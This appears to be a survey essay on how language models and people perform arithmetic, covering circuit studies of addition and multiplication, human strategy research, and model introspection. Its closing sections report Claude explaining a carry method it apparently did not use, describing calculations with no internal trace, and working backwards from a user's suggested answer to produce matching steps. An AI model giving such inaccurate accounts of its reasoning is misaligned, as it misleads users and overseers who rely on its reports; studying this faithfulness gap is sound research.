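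Another experiment would be to train a model from scratch on sums that never combine a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9. If the model uses a lookup table, it should fail on 36+59 because the table would have no entry for this pair, but if it adds by rotation, it should succeed because it can learn the positions of 6 and 9 from other sums.

The remainder labels provide an easier check. If they reflect decimal circles, the labels for addition should cluster at divisors such as 2, 5 and 10. If the model instead learned a bag of rules piecemeal, 3 and 7 would be more likely to appear too.

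### Why one answer may not fit every model

The detailed evidence for a single mechanism comes from Llama models, which read a number of up to three digits as one token. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. It used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answer to two-digit sums and differences. The 11 that best matched circles recovered 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

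That large gap doesn't show that Gemma adds without circles. Juan and colleagues measured at layer 43 of 48, just before the model writes its first digit. By then the model may have finished adding and converted the result into another form. Fu and colleagues could read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 even for numbers that span several tokens, so the circles may be present in models that use them differently.

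Of the 22 directions, 9 determine the digit Gemma is about to write. The other 13 barely affect that digit but hold the rest of the answer. When Juan and colleagues kept the 9 from a problem whose answer was 52 and took the 13 from one whose answer was 57, the model still wrote 5 first. Across such pairs, the second digit matched the answer to the problem that supplied the 13 in 77.6% of cases. The same division appeared in Mistral's Ministral 3 14B.

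This is hard to reconcile with the view that models work out each digit separately as they write it. Baeumel and colleagues could hardly read the units digit from earlier models when those models were about to write the hundreds digit. But they studied three-digit answers, while the swap used two-digit answers, where looking one column ahead already reaches the last digit. Repeating the swap with three-digit answers would show whether Gemma 4 holds the whole number in advance or only the next digit.

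## How far the accounts extend to multiplication

Researchers developed the four accounts mainly by studying addition. Multiplication is much harder for a model that answers directly. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* reports GPT-4's accuracy on 100 problems of each size. GPT-4 got at least 99% of sums right with numbers of up to five digits, but its accuracy on products fell from 82% for two-digit numbers to 43% for three digits, 13% for four and 5% for five.

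### Why one pass is often not enough

In a sum of two numbers, each digit of the answer depends on one pair of digits and a carry of 0 or 1. In a product, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the ones column, column k of the answer collects all the pairs whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i + j = k

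digitₖ = (sₖ + carryₖ) mod 10

carryₖ₊₁ = (sₖ + carryₖ) / 10, rounded down

Bolton, Tilaye and Day illustrate how large these quantities get with 99×99 in *Close enough?*, an October 2026 study of multiplication errors.

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 81 | 0 | 81 | 1 | 8 |
| Tens | 81 + 81 = 162 | 8 | 170 | 0 | 17 |
| Hundreds | 81 | 17 | 98 | 8 | 9 |
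| Thousands | none | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands column adds the products of four pairs of digits, and the carry into it depends on six more pairs. The leading digits depend on even more pairs, but most of these make little difference to the size of the product, so a model can often get the first digit from a rough estimate, though this shortcut doesn't work for the middle digits.

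A model that has all the digit products still has to add them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write out its working. For 983×43, it correctly wrote the products 36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9, but then had to add all six in one step and wrote 43992 instead of 42269. Baeumel and colleagues had already found that sums of several numbers are hard for language models because the carries become difficult to predict.

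In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication itself is simple and that the difficulty comes from how models receive and process the numbers. Wei wrote the products of all pairs of binary digits into a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, the network correctly multiplied every pair tested, including numbers of 4,096 binary digits. The network repeats its update about once per digit, 4,106 times for the longest numbers, whereas a language model that answers immediately can't add steps for longer numbers.

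### The ends before the middle

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Both models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. This U-shaped pattern appeared with 6,480 training examples and with ten times as many.

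Deng and colleagues calculated how often a few digits of the operands are enough to determine a digit of the answer. The last digit of 48×39 needs only 8×9, which is 72, so it is 2. The tens digit needs 8×3, 4×9 and the 7 carried from 72, which add up to 67, so it is 7. The first digits of the operands narrow down the first digit of the answer but don't always determine it. For 93×47, they give 90×40, or 3,600, but the true product is 4,371. The answer digits that need only a few input digits are the ones the models get right. Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and use more input digits only as training continues.

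Other experiments confirm this order in small transformers. In *Explaining and Tuning*, a one-layer network that multiplied five-digit numbers by a single digit learned the first and last digits of the answer fastest. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers multiplying 50-digit numbers by one digit learn from both ends at once. A model learning the schoolbook procedure would master the first digit last, because every carry comes before it. These models learn it early, which suggests that they have a separate way to estimate the size of the product.

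Deng and colleagues also argue that models don't use partial products, the intermediate results that people add up in long multiplication, such as 12×30 and 12×4 for 12×34. They fine-tuned the two models on two-digit multiplication and tested them on the partial products of four traditional methods. Accuracy rose by 10 to 18 percentage points for three of the methods but was only about 5% for the fourth, repeated addition. When they instead trained the models on partial products, accuracy on the full problems fell by 0.2 to 3.7 points for Llama and 6.1 to 20.3 points for Gemma.

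The paper treats it as suspicious that three methods improved together, since a model would probably use only one of them. But 12×4, a partial product of 12×34, is also a multiplication problem, so any model that gets better at multiplying should get better at it too. Training on 12×4 and 12×30 doesn't teach a model to combine the results, so it isn't surprising that this training failed to improve full multiplication. Both tests look only at answers, so they could miss partial products that a model computes internally. The U-shape is therefore better supported than the claim about partial products.

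### Networks that do learn to multiply

Examining a model that multiplies successfully gives a more direct answer. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small network to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network had two layers with four attention heads each and wrote the last digit of the answer first. One copy, which saw only problems and answers, got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full answers. A network with 12 layers did no better.

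The other copy was first trained on examples that included written working, such as 48 + 360 for 12×34. At each stage of training, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working until none was left. The network then answered every test problem correctly without writing any working.

They found that in this network's first layer, each attention head reads one digit from each number and stores the combination at an earlier position in the text. For example, at the position of the second number's hundreds digit, one head combines the tens digits of both numbers and another combines the ones digit of the first number with the hundreds digit of the second. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieve the combinations that digit depends on.

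Bai and colleagues call these stored values partial products, but a head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors for the two digits, not their product. This sum gives each pair of digits its own location, much as Claude's lookup features do, and another part of the network must then turn "7 and 8" into 56. A linear probe could also read the column total including the carry, sₖ + carryₖ, much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed.

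The successful network's representations of digits also follow waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A fit with six terms, including a constant, accounted for a median of 99% of the variation across the ten digits in the final layer and 84% in the embeddings. The embedding result is weaker evidence than it appears, because six terms would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random values. Still, the waves are evidence that a code also found in addition is useful for multiplication.

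The network that saw only answers learned the digits at both ends and then stopped improving. Bai and colleagues argue that ordinary training settles on a solution that never connects the middle digits to all the inputs they depend on. To test this, they trained a new network, again without written working, to predict the column total at each digit as well as the answer, and its accuracy reached 99%. The network's design therefore does not prevent it from learning multiplication, at least for numbers of this length.

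But ordinary training sometimes works. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% accuracy through fine-tuning. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found that a much smaller change can be enough. They trained a six-layer network on a million products of four-digit numbers, with no intermediate steps written out. With spaces between the digits, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while a single run without spaces reached 1%.

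A model predicts each digit from the position just before it. Without spaces, that position also has to represent the previous digit, but if it holds a space, it is free for the calculation. Satariyan and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation but haven't ruled out others, such as the extra positions giving the network more room to compute. Spaces alone aren't enough, since Deng and colleagues used them too and their models still failed on the middle digits. But Deng and colleagues' largest training set was about a fifteenth the size of Satariyan and colleagues', which deliberately included many problems with a lot of carries.

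At the space before each digit, the network with spaces represents the incoming carry, which can be as high as 30 in these problems, as a position on a ring. Satariyan and colleagues paired problems that had carries of 5 and 10 into the thousands column but nearly always the same column sum. When they copied the vector at the space from one problem to the other after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to match the copied carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums rarely differed, the vector might hold the column total including the carry, rather than the carry separately.

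Most of the network's remaining mistakes were off by one in the middle digits, as a slightly wrong position on the ring would produce. This is close to the view that models work digit by digit with an approximate carry. But the network only multiplied, and its format suited carrying, so it shows what a transformer can learn but not what a language model learns from ordinary text.

### Wrong digits that stay even or odd

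Bolton and colleagues examined the errors that five small language models, none specially trained for the experiment, made on 16,991 multiplication problems. The problems ranged from 1-digit by 1-digit to 3-digit by 4-digit and included every pair of two-digit numbers. The models continued a bare prompt such as "99×55=".

In Qwen3.5-2B, wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1% of the true product. Of 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, meaning both were even or both were odd. For 99×55, which is 5445, the model would be much more likely to replace the second 4, the tens digit, with a 2 or a 6 than with a 3 or a 5. Random errors would preserve parity 44.4% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

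| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The effect is absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Gemma reads each digit as a separate token. Llama normally reads up to three digits as one token, but it didn't show the effect even when the digits were separated by spaces. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be so inaccurate that they are nearly guessing. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right and still preserved parity in 91% of its wrong hundreds digits. Better arithmetic doesn't go with a stronger effect either, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than the larger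 one.

Bolton and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.5-2B tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. The parity of the tens digit is less obvious than the parity of the whole number, but it takes little computation to find. A number's last two digits determine its remainder when divided by 4, so the last digit and that remainder together determine whether the tens digit is even. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its operands. In 99×55, both operands leave a remainder of 3, so the product leaves the same remainder as 3×3, which is 1. The product also ends in 5, so its last two digits must be 05, 25, 45, 65 or 85, and its tens digit is even. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this method, but the method would explain the pattern without any carrying.

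The pattern is hard to reconcile with the carry-noise model that Wen and colleagues proposed for addition. An off-by-one carry changes a digit's parity, so it can't explain the 92.7% of errors that preserve parity. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the carry-noise model to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, errors didn't cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number. The fit had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than a constant rate would.

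The poor fit is weaker evidence against approximate carries in general. The formula assumes equal noise on every problem, but carries in these products range from 0 to 17, and Wen and colleagues found that noise in addition grows with the number of operands. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, as expected if carries are approximate. But only the larger products reach those columns, so these figures are based on fewer cases.

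### What carries over from addition

Of these accounts, the bag of heuristics extends most directly to multiplication, because Nikankin and colleagues studied addition and multiplication in the same way. For Llama 3 8B, they used products that fit into one token, so 12×34 could appear but 99×99 could not. The model solved 84% of these multiplications and 97% of the additions. Llama 3 70B solved 99% of the multiplications. They describe in detail only the three attention heads that all four operations share, so the role of most of the 17 other heads the model needs for multiplication is unknown.

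Rules of thumb about a single operand are also more useful in multiplication than in addition. Knowing that one operand is even doesn't narrow down the last digit of a sum unless the other operand is known too, but it guarantees that a product is even. Likewise, if one operand ends in 0, so does the product. A model can therefore rule out many wrong products with neurons that respond to only one operand. The parity errors might occur when these rules work but more demanding ones fail, although nobody has yet traced those errors to particular neurons.

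The evidence for circles is more mixed. On problems of the form a×1.5, the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted reproduced only 66% of the effect of GPT-J's actual vector, while nine principal components reproduced 85%. The test is limited because the multiplier was always 1.5 and the model could have added half of a to a. It shows that the helix carries some information about one operand, but it doesn't show how a model combines two operands.

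Rotation doesn't extend simply to multiplication. To add 7 to 8 on the circle of period 10, a model adds their angles, 252° and 288°. To multiply 8 by 7, it would have to add the angle for 8 seven times, which gives 2,016°, or 216° after five full turns, the position of 6, the last digit of 56. But the number of repetitions depends on the second number, so a fixed rule for adding two angles isn't enough. A lookup table for pairs of digits avoids this problem, and the stored pairs in Bai and colleagues' network are a step towards one.

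An estimate combined with an exact last digit would explain why the first and last digits of a product are easier to get right than the middle ones. The logarithmic size line that Zhu and colleagues found could supply the estimate, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. Slide rules multiply this way, but these studies don't test whether language models do. For two-digit sums, such an estimate and the last digit can determine the answer. But for a product near 5,000, an estimate that could be off by 1.1% in either direction covers a range of 110, which contains about 11 numbers with the right last digit. Knowing whether the tens digit is even would rule out about half of them.

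## How people do mental arithmetic, and what people and models report about it

When adults add small numbers in their heads, they remember many of the answers, derive others from sums they know, and sometimes count. They often don't work through columns and carries. Researchers need to know which methods people use in order to compare models with them. Psychologists study this by timing answers, recording mistakes and asking people how they reached each answer.

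### Remembering, deriving and counting

Someone adding 5 and 7 can recall 12, break the problem into 5+5=10 and 10+2=12, or count up seven from 5. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* calls these strategies retrieval, decomposition and counting. In *Give or Take*, an experiment that mixed arithmetic with sentences, people reported retrieving the answer to 63% of additions, counting for 24% and transforming the problem into an easier one for 10%. Earlier studies found similar rates of retrieval. LeFevre and colleagues reported 71% for one-digit numbers, and Lemaire and Arnaud reported 57% for two-digit sums.

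Campbell and Fugelsang (2001), in *Strategy choice for arithmetic verification*, asked 48 Canadian students to judge whether addition equations such as 3+4=8 were true. After each equation, the students chose their strategy from a list. On 39.5% of trials they reported that the equation looked right or wrong, and on 23.9% that they had remembered the answer and compared it. But on 33.1% they reported calculating, even though the numbers being added ranged only from 2 to 9.

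The students were slower and less accurate with larger numbers, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. Campbell and Fugelsang counted a problem as small if the product of its two numbers was at most 25.

| | Small sums | Large sums |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.42 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| Errors | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| Reported calculation | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Large sums took longer partly because students calculated the answers more often, and calculating took about half a second longer than remembering. But even when students reported remembering the answer, large sums took 0.21 seconds longer than small ones.

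The way a problem is written also affects how people solve it. Students reported calculating for 25% of equations written in digits and 41% of those written in words, such as "three + four = eight". This fits a model by Siegler and Shipley in which people choose a strategy based on its speed and chance of success. People rarely see sums written in words, so their memory for those sums is less reliable and calculation becomes more attractive. Siegler also found that the same child may use different strategies for the same problem as their skill develops.

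With larger numbers, people have more methods to choose from. *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* distinguishes children who use the school method, starting with the ones, from those who break the problem into parts and work from left to right. For 36+59, someone working from the left might add 30 and 50 to get 80, then add 15 (6+9) to get 95. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes similar choices in multiplication, where rounding a number and correcting afterwards can be easier than multiplying directly, as in computing 49×6 as 50×6 minus 6.

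### Exact sums and estimates

People seem to represent exact sums and estimates differently. In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) taught eight bilingual students new arithmetic problems in Russian and in English. Some problems required an exact sum, such as 54+48, and others required an estimate of a cube root or logarithm. The students had two training sessions in each language and then took tests in both.

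Spelke and Tsivkin's bilingual participants solved exact problems faster in the language in which they had practised them, even when that language was English and although all of them preferred to do elementary arithmetic in Russian. Language made no difference to estimates. Practice with estimates helped just as much with new numbers, while new exact sums took longer than practised ones. Spelke and Tsivkin infer that people store exact number facts at least partly in a specific language, perhaps as strings of words, but represent approximate numbers as blurred positions on a number line.

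That experiment tested only eight students, and its exact and approximate problems differed in other ways. For example, a cube root involves one number and a sum involves two. A 1999 study by Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues used addition for both kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *MIT, French researchers find different kinds of math use different parts of the brain*, bilingual people again found exact answers to sums such as 57+43 faster in the language they had trained in, but estimated sums equally well in both languages. Brain imaging showed that exact addition engaged an area active when people remember verbal material, while estimation engaged a network for visual and spatial tasks.

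### How people reject wrong answers

People can often tell that an answer is wrong without working out the right one. The sum of two even or two odd numbers is always even, so 2+2=5 can't be true. Krueger and Hallford found in 1984 that people quickly reject sums that break this rule, as Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) recount. The same happens in multiplication, where people reject 6×4=23 faster than 6×4=22, although 23 is closer to the correct answer (*Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*).

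However, people may not be applying a rule about odd and even numbers. *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition* found a strong effect when both numbers were even, and considers whether even answers just look more familiar. If so, people could reject 2+2=5 quickly without checking whether its numbers are even or odd.

People also use size to check a proposed sum. *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification* reports that people reject a sum that is wrong by 13 faster than they accept a correct one. They probably notice that the number is implausible without retrieving the answer.

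People use last digits too. A multiple of 5 has to end in 0 or 5, so people can tell that 15×4=62 is wrong without working out the product. *Do people combine the parity- and five-rule checking strategies in product verification?* found that people reject such equations faster than ones that only have the wrong parity. They were no faster still when an equation broke both rules, such as 29×5=142. The study concludes that people use whichever single check works best.

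### Where people and models match

Several findings about models have a rough counterpart in this research, but few match closely.

| In models | Closest finding in people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup features for pairs of digits | Memory for single-digit sums | Similar facts, but models also look up rough sizes |
| A rough total and an exact last digit | Separate systems for estimates and exact sums | Similar division, different use |
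| Neurons for even totals or ranges of totals | Quick rejection of answers with the wrong parity or size | Similar rules, combined differently |
| More errors on longer numbers | More errors on larger single-digit sums | Similar pattern, probably different causes |
| Numbers on circles | None known for arithmetic | No known counterpart |

Claude's arithmetic most closely matches people's in its use of a memorised addition table. Many people know from memory that 6+9 is 15, and Claude has a feature for 6 plus 9. But Claude's feature supplies only the final 5 of a two-digit total. Claude has another feature that combines a number near 36 with a number near 60, and people don't learn a table of approximate sums like this at school.

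The resemblance is weaker for estimates. In the bilingual experiments, people gave either an exact sum or an estimate, depending on the question. Claude combines a rough total with an exact last digit to answer a single exact question. The human studies don't show that people do this, although the researchers suspect that people's exact and approximate systems interact.

People seem able to check a last digit separately. Spelke and Tsivkin made their wrong answers differ from the right ones only in the tens digit. For example, the choices for 54+48 were 92 and 102. They worried that students would otherwise spot a wrong last digit after the first step, without finishing the addition. These wrong answers resemble GPT-J's most common errors, which are ten too high or too low.

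The parity and size checks look like Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but people in these experiments were judging an answer they were given, while the model's heuristics produce the answer. In the model, each rule that a candidate answer satisfies raises its logit, so a candidate that breaks two rules misses both increases. People were no quicker to reject an equation that broke both the parity rule and the five rule than one that broke only the five rule. The comparison is loose because rejection speed isn't a logit, but it suggests that people choose one check while the model adds up the effects of many.

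People and models both make more errors on larger problems, but people's difficulty starts with smaller numbers. People have more trouble with 8+7 than with 3+2, while Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 10,000 sums of two numbers up to 99. Models' errors become frequent on long numbers, often because they misjudge carries or misalign digits. People also take longer on larger problems, but a single forward pass has no such slowdown because it uses the same layers for every sum.

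People and Qwen3.5-2B also seem to make different multiplication errors. Most human errors are multiples of one of the numbers being multiplied, according to *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic*. For example, people may answer 28 for 8×4, which is the right answer to 7×4. This error changes the tens digit from odd to even, while Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers usually preserve whether that digit is odd or even. However, the human errors come from the times tables and most of the model's come from larger products, so a fair comparison would need both to answer the same questions.

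It is harder to find a counterpart in the brain for a model's number circles. The brain does have some periodic codes. Grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of where they are, fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Different groups have different spacings, much as a model's circles have different periods. But grid cells are known for encoding location, and this resemblance isn't evidence that people add numbers by rotating them on circles.

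### Arithmetic and language in brains and models

In people, arithmetic can survive severe damage to language. Varley and colleagues found in 2005 that patients who had largely lost their grammar could still solve arithmetic problems with nested structures. Brain imaging by Amalric and Dehaene shows that mathematical thought consistently activates a network around the intraparietal sulci, grooves towards the back of the brain, and involves the classical language areas little.

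This need not conflict with the finding that people remember exact sums in a particular language, because remembering words and processing grammar are different tasks. MIT News describes the area that Dehaene's team linked to exact arithmetic as one used in verbal memory, but not a primary language area. But the separation isn't complete. Nakai and Okanoya found that the structure of a sentence can affect how people process an arithmetic expression, and vice versa.

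In October 2026, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for a similar separation in five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. They compared ten tasks, including these:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculate with digits | 2 * 1 + 3 = 5 |
| Calculate with words | two times one plus three equals five |
| Rewrite without calculating | 2 * 1 + 3 becomes "two times one plus three" |
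| Find the first calculation | In 6 + 2 * 5, it is 2 * 5 |
| Analyse a sentence | Find the main word of the smallest phrase in "many students study" |
| Make a verb agree | "The keys on the cabinet" continues with "are" |

For each task, they used 500 pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference, and treated the most important 2.5% as the task's circuit. To see whether a grammar circuit could do sums, they ran the model on a sum, keeping that circuit's connections intact and replacing the values on every other connection with those from a different sum.

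They scored the result as

F = (mixed − other) / (intact − other),

where each term measures how strongly the model favours the right answer: in the mixed run, on the other sum, and in the intact model. A score of 1 means that the borrowed circuit does the job as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it doesn't help.

Circuits for arithmetic generally did poorly on language tasks, and language circuits did poorly on arithmetic. This was true even of the two tasks designed to be as similar as possible, which were finding the first calculation in an expression and analysing the structure of a sentence. How similar two circuits were depended more on the task than on whether the prompt contained digits or words. The circuits for calculating with digits and with words were relatively similar, but the circuits for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 and for rewriting it in words were not.

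When Kisako and colleagues grouped the tasks by how their circuits performed, the groupings for the five models agreed moderately well. The average agreement was between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on the number of groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, some models couldn't do all the tasks. For example, Qwen3-1.7B got only 43% of the verb questions right, so its circuit for that task is hard to interpret.

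The separation also depends partly on how many connections the researchers include in each circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for rewriting an expression in words could calculate reasonably well. This is probably because the fixed 2.5% cutoff can include connections that the task doesn't need. The effect weakened when the researchers kept only as many connections as each task required. They used a single method to find the circuits and mainly examined the first token of each answer. They also warn that circuits with little overlap may still share a few important connections.

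Both brains and models thus seem to keep arithmetic largely apart from grammar. But a similarity in where the processing happens is little evidence of a similarity in method. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not calculate as people do, because the circuit that finds the first calculation in an expression couldn't fully solve the expression, and the circuit that solves the expression couldn't fully find the first calculation. A model might compute several terms at once instead of working through them in order.

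People and models both respond differently when sums are written in words. Students in Campbell and Fugelsang's study calculated more and relied less on memory. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with words too, its accuracy falling from 96.0% to 85.2%, but it used a similar circuit for both formats. Naganna and colleagues likewise found that most of the neurons that matter for addition are shared across symbols, words and code.

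### Claude's explanation of 36+59

A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, got the answer 95, and then asked how Claude had worked it out. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The circuit that researchers traced for the sum on its own has no step that carries a 1. They found the same kinds of features when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the mismatch.

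Parts of the explanation are close to the truth. Claude does combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But the 9 in 95 comes from a rough estimate of the total, which Claude doesn't mention.

Anthropic suggests that this happens because Claude learns to explain arithmetic and to do it in different ways. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, who usually describe carrying. Nobody shows it how to calculate within a forward pass, so it develops its own method during training. The conversation doesn't test this suggestion.

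A model's explanation of its arithmetic could plausibly differ from the method it used. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains itself in later forward passes, with its answer already in the text. Those passes can use internal vectors left over from the calculation, but they don't have to. Anyone who knows the school method could write a convincing account from the numbers in 36 + 59 = 95 alone, whatever method produced the answer.

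The traced graph starts from the 95, so it shows how Claude reached the answer, not how it composed the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* distinguishes two possibilities that look the same from outside. The later computation that produces the explanation may ignore the internal cause of the answer, or it may use that cause without naming it. Researchers could test this by replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9" during the calculation while keeping 95 as the written answer. If the explanation then mentioned 9+9, it would depend on the earlier calculation. If it still described 6+9, this would suggest that Claude had reconstructed the steps from the text.

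A written explanation may also be too simple for the process it describes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model finding √144, which might retrieve the fact that 12×12 is 144, apply a square-root method and match the problem to a familiar kind, all at the same time. A written account usually gives one sequence of steps, so it can leave out most of the process even if every step it describes is real.

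### How well people report their own arithmetic

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), participants in experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977 confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the causes.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that neither a person nor a model can observe the mechanism that produced an answer, and that people who ask "why did you say that?" want reasons, not a list of active neurons. This fairly defends Claude's reply as a justification, since carrying the 1 does prove that 95 is correct. But the user asked how Claude got the answer, and Claude described steps it apparently hadn't taken. A person could describe the steps of a sum accurately without knowing anything about neurons.

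People's reports of how they do arithmetic are somewhat informative. When Campbell and Fugelsang's students reported calculating an answer, they took longer, and their times rose more steeply with the size of the numbers, than when they reported remembering it. Asking about strategies could have changed how people solved the problems, so the researchers gave the same test to another 48 people without asking, and found the same pattern of times and errors.

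Reports are less reliable for very fast processes. In one study, 51 of 90 adults reported remembering the answer to every sum of two different numbers from 1 to 4. Yet their response time rose by an average of 46 milliseconds each time the total increased by 1. Uittenhove and colleagues, who ran the study, proposed that these adults were counting, at a few tens of milliseconds per step, and that it felt like remembering because they were aware only of the result.

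Chen and Campbell (2017), in *“Compacted” procedures for adults' simple addition*, disagree, arguing that people retrieve these answers from memory. If people counted through both numbers, 1+4 and 2+3 should take equally long because both total 5, but people took 795 milliseconds for 1+4 and 843 for 2+3. They argue that a model of memory in which similar facts interfere with each other predicts the response times better.

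Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, reply that interference should also slow people down on somewhat larger sums, but response times didn't rise with the total for sums from 7 to 10 with at least one number above 4. They also object that Chen and Campbell found a smooth pattern only by excluding sums to 9 and 10. The dispute remains open, and participants' reports can't resolve it, because people would report remembering the answer whether they retrieved it or counted automatically.

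The same problem may affect the parity rule. The students in Campbell and Fugelsang's experiment reported using whether numbers were odd or even on only 2.2% of trials. They may have rarely needed the rule for such easy sums, or they may have rejected some answers because of parity without noticing. The experiment didn't measure the effect of parity, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

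Someone who remembers that 6+9 is 15 may have no intermediate steps to report. Immediate answers from models are similar in this respect, but people often report that they just knew the answer, while Claude described a procedure.

### Can models report their internal states?

Despite Claude's mistake, models may still be able to report some of what happens inside them. Lindsey at Anthropic tested this by adding a concept's vector to a model's residual stream and then asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), large models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can often detect the change and identify the concept.

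*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria, taken from Lindsey, for when such a report counts as introspection:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- This influence must stay inside the model, so the model can't infer its state from text it has already written.
- The report must come from an internal representation of the state, and not just a direct translation of the state into words.

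Claude's account of 36+59 is inaccurate. The September 2026 study reports evidence that in other cases, models process information about their own states before they answer. Its experiments changed the models' internal values but not the text they could see, so the models couldn't have inferred the change from the prompt.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that detection doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, because a model might register that something is unusual without representing that its internal state has been altered. They compared internal changes with prompts that pushed four open models towards a concept through text alone. The models often misidentified the text as an internal intervention, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, so their result casts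 doubt on the interpretation of Lindsey's experiment but doesn't directly refute it.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal values. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels at least as well. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels in one of these experiments so that the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the model's predictions fell to near chance. In those cases, the models' apparent self-knowledge could come entirely from the prompt, much as a model can write the schoolbook explanation of 36+59=95 from the numbers alone.

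Training may improve models' reports about their own processing. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* reports that small models can be directly trained to identify which sentence researchers had disturbed in the model's internal processing. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may add a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which is closer to the arithmetic case, examines whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms and whether they can do so better than other models trained to explain those mechanisms.

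Being good at detecting inserted concepts might not help a model explain how it does sums. Reporting that a concept is present requires information about one internal state, but explaining how Claude got 95 from 36 + 59 requires information about how several states combined. An inserted concept is also an unusual disturbance, whereas nothing unusual happens when Claude does this sum.

### When the working comes first

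If Claude had written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" before its answer, the same explanation could have been true, because the model could have used the written carry to compute the tens digit.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses four-digit sums with written working. Each line states the digits in a column, the incoming carry, their total, the digit to write and the outgoing carry. The experiment changes only the incoming carry to isolate its effect on the next result. For example, if the model relies on the written carry in 36+59, changing it from 1 to 0 should change the tens digit from 9 to 8.

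Written steps aren't always the cause of an answer. A model that can add 36 and 59 in one pass might produce the answer without using the steps it writes. But models often get very long sums wrong when they answer at once, so if writing out steps makes those answers reliable, the steps must be helping to produce them.

Anthropic found that Claude's written reasoning only sometimes matched its internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal features represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64, as its written steps described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps reported a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to produce intermediate steps that would lead there.

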